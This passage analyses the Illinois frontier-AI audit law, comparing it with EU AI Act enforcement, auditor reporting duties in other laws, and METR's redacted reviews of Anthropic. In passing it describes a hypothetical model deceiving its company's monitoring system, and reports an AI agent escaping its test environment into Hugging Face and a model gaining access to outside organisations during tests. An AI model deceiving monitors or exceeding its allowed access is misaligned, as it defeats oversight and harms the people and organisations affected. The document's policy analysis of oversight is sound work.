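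Section 10(d) gives the state no right to demand the unredacted audit report or the auditor's working papers. Oddly, section 15(f) still exempts from the state's Freedom of Information Act "any unredacted version" of the report that the agency or the attorney general possesses, along with any working papers the state holds. The state might get such material if an employee leaked it, a developer volunteered it, or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit.

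The drafting history suggests how this happened. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 11, would have let the state see the report on request with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". It didn't exempt audit reports from public records requests, so a developer could reasonably have feared that a competitor would get its secrets from the state. Edly-Allen's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, added the exemption but also allowed wider redactions. The exemption alone would have addressed most of that fear. A drafter copying the Illinois clause could keep the exemption and restore the May 11 wording on redactions, which would give the attorney general something close to the full report without exposing it to the public.

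Section 15(f) also contains an error. It exempts reports that employees make "under Section 30", but the protections for employees who report wrongdoing are in section 20. Section 30 covers how the Act relates to other laws, so the exemption, read literally, protects no one. A court might correct the reference, but an employee deciding whether to tell the state that the company misled its auditor would have some reason to hesitate.

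### Audits without an end date

The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no date by which the auditor has to finish. The 30-day period for publication begins only when the developer receives the report. A developer could hire an auditor in November 2028, take months to produce documents and receive its first report late in 2029 without missing any stated deadline. The attorney general could at some point claim that the developer had failed to have the audit performed, but the Act does not specify when. A developer that expects a bad report has a reason to delay giving the auditor access, because doing so also delays publication.

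The Act also does not define the period an audit must cover. The framework duty and the audit duty both start on January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that month would find almost no record of compliance with the framework under the Act. Requiring the developer to publish the report on each calendar year by, say, the following June would solve both problems.

### Incident reports outside the audit

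The auditor checks compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, which gives a developer 72 hours to notify the agency and the attorney general. (If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.)

The audit and the incident-reporting rules overlap a little, because a framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. Suppose a model deceives the company's monitoring system outside any test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act counts this as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer's staff log it as a minor fault and tell no one outside the company. An auditor who found the log could criticise the staff for not following the framework's procedure, but the required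 audit does not cover whether the company broke the 72-hour rule. An audit of incident reporting would have been especially useful because failing to report an incident, which Section 25 punishes, is one of the hardest breaches for an outsider to discover. Changing "this Section" to "this Act" would extend the audit to incident reports.

### Models below the computing threshold

The Act's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks). A base model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

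In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, made the same point on social media, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so Anthropic was counting roughly the operations that the Illinois definition includes.

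Those models are therefore not frontier models under the Act, although some were among the most capable in the world when they came out. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for them, apply its framework to them or report incidents that involve only them. An auditor checking compliance with section 10 would have little reason to examine them beyond confirming that they fell below the threshold.

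Anthropic could still be subject to the audit. Its statement covers only "most" models, so some may be above the threshold, and one is enough to make a company with Anthropic's revenue a large frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the thread that backslashN started, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's figures also don't show how much computing power Google, Meta or OpenAI used. And a developer may choose to apply its framework to all of its models, whatever the Act requires. The 2028 audit will probably take place but cover only part of what Anthropic sells.

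The problem could grow as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could now build an equally able model with about 10^26, which is the Act's threshold. These numbers are one commenter's estimates, but there is little doubt that training is becoming more efficient. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025), and it expected later models to be much bigger.

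A change of tense in the definition of a frontier developer makes the problem worse. The May 11 amendment covered a person who "has trained" a frontier model, whereas the Act covers one who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model. A company that trained one very large model in 2026 and only smaller ones afterwards could argue in 2028 that it no longer trains frontier models and so owes no audit, even if it still sells the large model.

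The state also has no easy way to check how much computing power a model took to train, because transparency reports have to list a model's languages and intended uses but not that figure. The agency could ask for it in the yearly disclosure statement that section 18 requires, since it decides what else goes on the form. Changing the threshold would take a new law. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions and recommend updates. The Act instead leaves this to an annual report by the emergency management agency, first due by January 1, 2029, which must include recommended changes "if any".

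A better measure is hard to find. AI companies have recently discussed basing shared limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan warns that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which the Illinois count includes. A drafter might do better to use the threshold only to decide which companies the law covers, then apply the framework and the audit to every general-purpose model those companies release or use heavily themselves.

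### Complying through federal law

Section 17 lets a developer satisfy the Act by following federal rules instead. The agency is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet four conditions, and the developer then declares that it will comply through one of them. The federal rules must:

- set standards for incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act, although the reports need not go to Illinois
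- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways
- require independent audits, under requirements at least substantially equivalent to the Act's, of both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting

(The Act counts the point about where the reports go as a separate condition, which makes four.)

The audit condition is broader than the audit Illinois itself requires, because the Illinois audit leaves out incident reporting. A federal law that copied section 10(d) word for word might therefore fail to meet the condition, as might the FRONTIER Act, which has a narrower audit clause. Governor Pritzker gave no sign that he expected a federal substitute soon. When he signed the Act, he called Congress and the president "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims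 to mitigate risks*.

If a federal law ever qualifies, the penalties under the Act will be uncertain. A developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rules violates the Act under section 17, but section 25 doesn't list that violation. Where the two laws overlap, the attorney general would have a good argument for a fine. The Act deems a developer compliant only "to the extent" that it follows the federal rules, so a developer that skipped the federal audit would lose that protection and could face the ordinary fine for a missing Illinois audit. If Illinois has no equivalent of a federal duty, there might be no state fine for breaching it.

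### How the Senate rewrote the clause

The audit clause went through the legislature in under three weeks. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, and the May 11 amendment replaced its entire text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate adopted four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill 52 to 5 the same day. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27.

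The audit clause took its final form in the amendment of May 19.

| Point | May 11 amendment | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Who may audit | Any third party that follows best practices | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer and no pay tied to the result |
| Access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under security protocols |
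| Breaches to report | Any the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| Publication | Redacted report, no deadline | Redacted report and summary within 30 days |

Most of these changes made the audit more credible. The main exceptions are the security protocols and the change from any breach to "material deviations", which lets an auditor leave out breaches it considers minor. Senators greatly expanded the audit clause after May 11 but left the list of punishable breaches unchanged.

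*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances as advocates say it's only the first step* (Schweikert, 2026) attributes the changes to recommendations and requests by the emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The article doesn't match each change to the group that wanted it, so it is unclear who asked for the state to receive less. The rule on auditors' competence has a more obvious origin in a May 13 complaint by the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

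### Who supported and opposed the audit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Secure AI testified for the bill. OpenAI called it a step towards a national standard for the most capable models. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply when a news outlet asked for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. TechNet, another trade group, objected to the audit clause.

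The bill's $500 million revenue threshold exempts almost every startup from the audit, although Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, told senators that audits would be an expensive burden for companies with few or no lawyers. He also warned, more plausibly, that companies adapting other developers' large models might count as frontier developers, because the computing power used for the original model may count towards the total. Those companies would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but would need an auditor only if their revenue also passed the threshold.

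NetChoice's Amy Bos made the most detailed objection. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or strike out section 10(d). Bos argued that frontier model safety has no accepted auditing standards and no system for certifying auditors, so a developer would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines of up to $3 million. In testimony to a House committee a week earlier, Bos had suggested that the state first commission a study of whether qualified auditors and technical standards existed. Bos also criticized in that testimony a ban on models that pose "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a definition of child safety risk, neither of which is in the Act.

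The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that lawmakers had looked into whether auditors were available. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes him describing a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, along with large international accounting firms that could do the work. He may be right, and the Act gives the firms until 2028 to prepare. Bos is also wrong that the bill sets no standard for what audits should assess, since the auditor has to check compliance with section 10.

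The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but, as Bos points out, none have been written for frontier model safety. If a court held that an audit counts only when it meets every condition in subsection (d), a developer that hired the best available firm might still risk a fine under section 25. A court could avoid that result by reading "as required by subsection (d)" more loosely, but that would weaken the attorney general's case against a developer that had blocked its auditor. Listing refusal of access as a separate breach in section 25 would remove this conflict.

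## How the EU reaches the same ends through its regulator

The EU's AI Act relies on a regulator instead of a yearly compliance audit. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission can demand more from a developer than an Illinois auditor can, and its fines can be far larger than those in Illinois. But an Illinois auditor must check a developer every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, while the AI Office is not required to check any particular company in a given year.

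The Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The EU rules could therefore cover some Anthropic models that fall below the Illinois threshold.

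### From a written request to a recall

The Commission can start by requesting the documentation that the Act requires a developer to draw up, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91, European Commission consolidated text). The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they send.

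A request under Article 91 for every outside evaluation from the past year would cover a report even if the EU regulator didn't know it existed, such as one telling a developer that its tests for bioweapons knowledge were too easy. Article 91 also does not provide for the redactions that Illinois allows.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model, but Article 92 requires it to consult a board of member states' representatives first. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

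*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on July 20, 2026, sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer may restrict how its auditor reads and copies documents.

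The Commission also chooses the experts, which avoids the main conflict of interest in a private audit. It must consider their contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, since developers are their main customers. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on the basis of an objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

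These powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than how a company behaved. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission search a developer's offices or compel employees to answer questions in person. To find out whether an executive really had the power to stop a release, the Commission must rely on documents, written answers and whatever the developer will discuss voluntarily.

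Article 93, in the European Commission's text, covers what happens next. The Commission may "request" three kinds of measures, and a developer that ignores the request risks a fine:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one
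- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but it may have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before it can order better risk assessment. A drafter copying this clause should add the missing article.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures before any formal case begins. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach.

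### Fines for bad answers and refused access

Under Article 101, in the European Commission's text, the maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine if the developer, intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
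- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92

The second and fourth items are separate offences, so the Commission can fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or refusing access without proving that the model was dangerous or that the developer neglected its safety duties. The word "incomplete" also covers omissions, which the Illinois Act probably does not, so a developer that leaves a bad test result out of its answer to the Commission risks a fine if the request covered that result.

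The information does not have to be materially false for the Commission to impose a fine, although the Commission must consider the gravity of the breach when it sets the amount. There is also no good-faith exception like the one in Illinois. A developer that made an honest mistake despite taking proper care should still avoid a fine, because the Commission has to show intent or negligence.

All this protects the Commission's own inquiries, not the work of an outside evaluator hired by the developer. A developer that gives doctored logs to its evaluator commits none of the last three breaches on the list unless it also gives the false information to the Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission would have to argue that the deception breached the duty to evaluate the model properly.

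Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The Commission has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose the fine. An information request or the opening of a case restarts this period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

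### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states the safety duties briefly, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, asks developers to write a framework, much as the US state laws do, and to assess at least once a year whether it is adequate and whether they have followed it. The assessment must record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. It is the closest EU equivalent to an Illinois audit, but developers carry it out themselves.

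The Code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this outside testing for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

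The second exception would be worth copying in an audit law. Excusing a developer only after a documented public search would meet NetChoice's objection about "non-existent auditors" without delaying the audit duty for everyone. The law would need to set fair terms for the search, because a developer could otherwise offer a fee or timetable that no competent firm would accept.

Signatories report to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, which covers:

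- what the model can do and how the developer expects people to use it
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind
- how it assessed and reduced the risks, with evaluation results and random samples of the inputs and outputs
- available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties permit, or an explanation of why there were none

The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim one. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may redact only what national security laws require them to. The EU regulator therefore automatically receives a nearly complete document,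 whereas the Illinois attorney general starts with a redacted one.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Developers can easily disagree with outsiders about when publication is necessary. The Code does not require them to publish an evaluator's full report. (The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, makes very large online platforms publish their audit reports.)

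Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. According to the law firm BCLP, these include two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Under the Code, a developer must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures for ten years after the model's release, even if it withdraws the model sooner. It must keep incident records for at least five years. The Code sets no period for the external evaluators' own notes, and a "detailed description" of a test is not the same as the raw logs. Years later, an investigator might have a good account of what the developer did but little evidence to check it against.

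### Developers that have not signed

The Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that has not signed has the same duties under the Act and faces the same powers and maximum fines, but it has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

The Code's terms on Model Reports, outside evaluators, publication and retention do not bind such a developer. The Commission can request similar information under Article 91, but it has to ask each time and can get only information that already exists. A developer that never hired an outside evaluator has no evaluator's report to provide. Article 55 requires it to evaluate its models, but the testing can be internal.

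The Code is not law even for signatories, so the Commission cannot fine a signatory just for skipping the external evaluation. It would have to show that the developer also breached the Act, most likely Article 55. The signatory would still lose its easiest way of proving compliance, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Illinois is stricter, because a developer that skips its audit breaches a legal duty that carries its own penalty.

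### Enforcement since August 2026

The fining powers began on schedule. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office started enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The implementing regulation took effect eight days later.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, did not delay any of this. It postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it left the duties on general-purpose models in place and added Articles 75a to 75d, under which the AI Office can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. These powers probably apply only to AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot,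 because Article 75 covers those systems, though the guide describes them as powers over model developers. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" for model developers but contains no power to impose them.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30. If that number is right, the AI Office was checking the whole industry, not just companies that had made the news.

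The next requests concerned particular incidents. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office wrote to both companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

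Uuk also describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, that calls for full enforcement. The letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. That would take many skilled staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the three groups, which found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An audit mandate would shift much of this work and its cost to private firms, although the regulator would still need staff who could judge the quality of the audits.

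As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any model developer. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

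Any such case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over some of the riskiest things a developer does, because a model can cause serious harm before anyone outside the company can use it.

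## Deciding who receives the report and what the public sees

The EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer whenever it needs to. An attorney general who relies on a private audit has to wait for the report, which may arrive late, have passages missing, or never arrive.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to withhold any model that scores above a set level on a test of bioweapons knowledge. An auditor finds that executives released a model even though it scored above that level. Who learns about this, and how soon, depends on the law's reporting rules.

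### Five routes for a finding

| Route | Who can delay a finding | Who can edit it | Who can bury it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the board receives the report | Directors, for as long as they like | Directors, in anything they tell outsiders | Directors |
| The developer keeps the report and opens it on request | The developer, by answering slowly | The developer, if it may redact first | The developer, until someone asks |
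| The developer forwards the report | The developer, unless a firm deadline applies | The developer, through redactions | The developer, if a redaction covers the finding |
| The auditor sends the report to the regulator | The developer, by slowing the audit | The developer, by pressing for changes to the draft | The regulator, by ignoring it |
| The auditor must raise an alarm | The auditor, while judging how grave it is | The auditor | The auditor, by judging it minor |

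If the report goes only to the board, directors can dismiss executives who ignored a test, and no secrets leave the company. This works best when the directors are independent. Under the US Securities Exchange Act, a listed company's audit committee must consist of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, and the committee hires, pays and oversees the financial auditor. An AI law could copy that rule to stop executives from choosing the firm that reviews them. But directors owe their loyalty to the company, and if a report could lead to a fine, they have a reason to fix the problem without telling anyone, so someone outside the company needs the report as well as the board.

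SB 1047 would have made the unredacted report available to the attorney general on request. This keeps sensitive documents out of government files until an official has a reason to read them, but an official who hasn't seen the report may not know of one. Requesting a single company's report can also look like an accusation, so a cautious office may not ask. A regulator could avoid that by requesting every developer's report every year, but that would be much the same as requiring developers to submit them.

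Illinois makes the developer forward a redacted copy. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms send regulators the full audit report without undue delay and publish a version within three months of receiving the report. A platform may remove confidential or security-sensitive material from the public version, but it must give regulators its reasons. It also has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to set out what it will do about them.

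A developer that forwards the report itself still controls when the regulator receives it. As a simple safeguard, the auditor could notify the regulator on the day of signing, giving the date, the number of material deviations and a digital fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the document). The developer's deadline for forwarding the report would run from that notice, and the regulator could use the fingerprint to check that it had received the report the auditor signed.

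If the auditor sends the report directly to the regulator, the developer can't withhold it and can only influence it beforehand. Developers normally check a draft for errors, and they should, because auditors make mistakes. But a developer that is paying the auditor can also use this review to ask for softer wording. The law could give the developer ten business days to comment in writing and require the auditor to send the regulator those comments and the draft the developer saw. Some employees will speak less freely to an auditor who reports to the state, but this effect is probably small where the law already requires the company to publish much of the report.

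### When a finding cannot wait for the report

An annual report may be months away when the auditor discovers something serious. Several older laws therefore make auditors report some findings early.

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, in the text on govinfo, applies when the auditor of a public company comes across information that an illegal act has occurred or may have occurred. The auditor goes through these steps:

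1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely and how it could affect the company's accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure would justify a non-standard audit report or a resignation, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board.
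3. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the auditor doesn't get that copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead, but it must still send the report.

If the report reaches the board on a Monday, the board has until Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC by Wednesday. Private parties can't sue the auditor over what it says in that report. The SEC can fine an auditor that willfully fails to send the report, as well as anyone else who caused the failure.

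Only the final steps have strict deadlines. The first two have to happen "as soon as practicable", and management gets time to correct the problem before the auditor goes to the board. This delay makes sense for many accounting problems, but it could be too long if a dangerous model is already on sale. The materiality test would also need rewriting for AI, because skipping a safety test hardly affects a company's accounts. A drafter could instead make the test any material deviation from the law or the framework that management has not corrected within, say, ten business days.

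Reports under the last step are rare, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* (2025), which summarizes an SEC notice. Perhaps boards act quickly because they know what the auditor will have to do next. Auditors may also avoid concluding that all three conditions in step 2 hold, since they would then have to report a client. Either explanation would lead to few reports, so the number of reports can't show which is right.

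US food-safety law has a much shorter procedure. Under 21 U.S.C. 384d, accredited private auditors inspect foreign food facilities that want to certify their products for the US market. An auditor who discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health must immediately notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), identifying the facility and the condition. The auditor does not have to establish that anyone broke the law, and management gets no period in which to fix the problem first. (The same section also covers false statements that a facility's staff make to the auditor.)

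Unlike either US law, section 311 of Australia's Corporations Act requires a company's auditor to notify the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, of a suspected significant breach of the Act as soon as practicable and within 28 days. The auditor must also report a lesser breach if they believe that raising it with the directors or in the audit report won't deal with it adequately. They must do the same if anyone tries to coerce, manipulate or mislead the audit team, or otherwise interferes with the audit. An auditor who is refused documents may therefore have to report the client long before the audit is finished.

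An AI law could use all three rules. The FDA rule fits when the auditor learns that outsiders can access a dangerous model's files, because every day adds to the risk. The stages in section 10A suit a case where staff skipped a test on a model the company has since withdrawn, because they give the company a fair chance to respond. The Australian rule fits attempts to block or mislead the auditor. The law should define the triggers as concretely as possible, since under any of these rules an auditor can avoid making an awkward report by deciding that the problem isn't serious enough. It also needs to override confidentiality clauses, or the developer could threaten to sue an auditor who obeyed the law.

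### Who decides what to remove

A law that allows redactions has to settle who makes them, on what grounds, with what explanation, and who can object. Illinois lets the developer decide what to redact. Its rules are weakest on objections, because the officials who might object see only the redacted copy.

Some grounds for removing text are also much broader than others. A passage that describes how to get past a company's safeguards is dangerous no matter who reads it, and few readers would need it. "Trade secret" can cover almost anything a company knows about its own work, including facts readers need to judge the finding. In the bioweapons example, the developer could reasonably remove the test questions, but it should not be able to remove the score, the promised limit or the fact that executives released the model anyway.

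A better procedure would first give the regulator the full report. The developer would mark the passages it wants removed from the public copy, give a reason for each removal, and describe each passage briefly. The auditor would then state whether any of those passages mattered to the audit's conclusions. The regulator could order the developer to restore a passage, and the developer could ask a judge to read it in private and decide. Journalists and researchers should also be able to ask the regulator to review a redaction, although they would have to make their case without having read the removed text.

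The auditor's statement may be the most useful part of this procedure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, already includes a version of this statement in reports on companies that give it confidential information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the report's conclusions.

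### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work for Anthropic in 2026 is the best available example of an outside reviewer reading a developer's confidential evidence and then publishing what the developer allows. It was not a compliance audit, and no law required it.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports differed in how they dealt with material withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could compare them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report and described the redactions planned for the public version. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February risk report, did not assess whether the company was right to leave out non-public evidence, even though the report relied on it heavily. Lawmakers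 who want such omissions checked have to make that part of the auditor's job.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but changed none of their conclusions. Readers know this only because the reviewers told them. A statutory auditor should never work under a client's veto, even if the client doesn't use it.

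By then Anthropic was already moving to a different arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

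On November 5, METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), from August 12 to October 29 METR received internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

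METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The public can see part of the evidence for this, including an analysis of benchmark scores that gave a figure of about 1.9. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress could speed up further. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

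METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The table shows readers which conclusions they have to take on trust, but it doesn't let them check the result. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

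On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which partly disagrees with the company's August risk report. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review describes every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions, so readers can tell what was left out.

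The disagreement exposed a problem that a rule on redactions would not address. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty. A law should therefore require the published report to keep the auditor's own words, with each deletion marked, and should not let the developer rewrite the text.

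METR's handling of an earlier dispute is also worth copying. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the February risk report, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. In the original review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of a staff survey. If METR had published only the later review, readers would have found it harder to see what Anthropic originally got wrong.

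### The argument over the missing evidence

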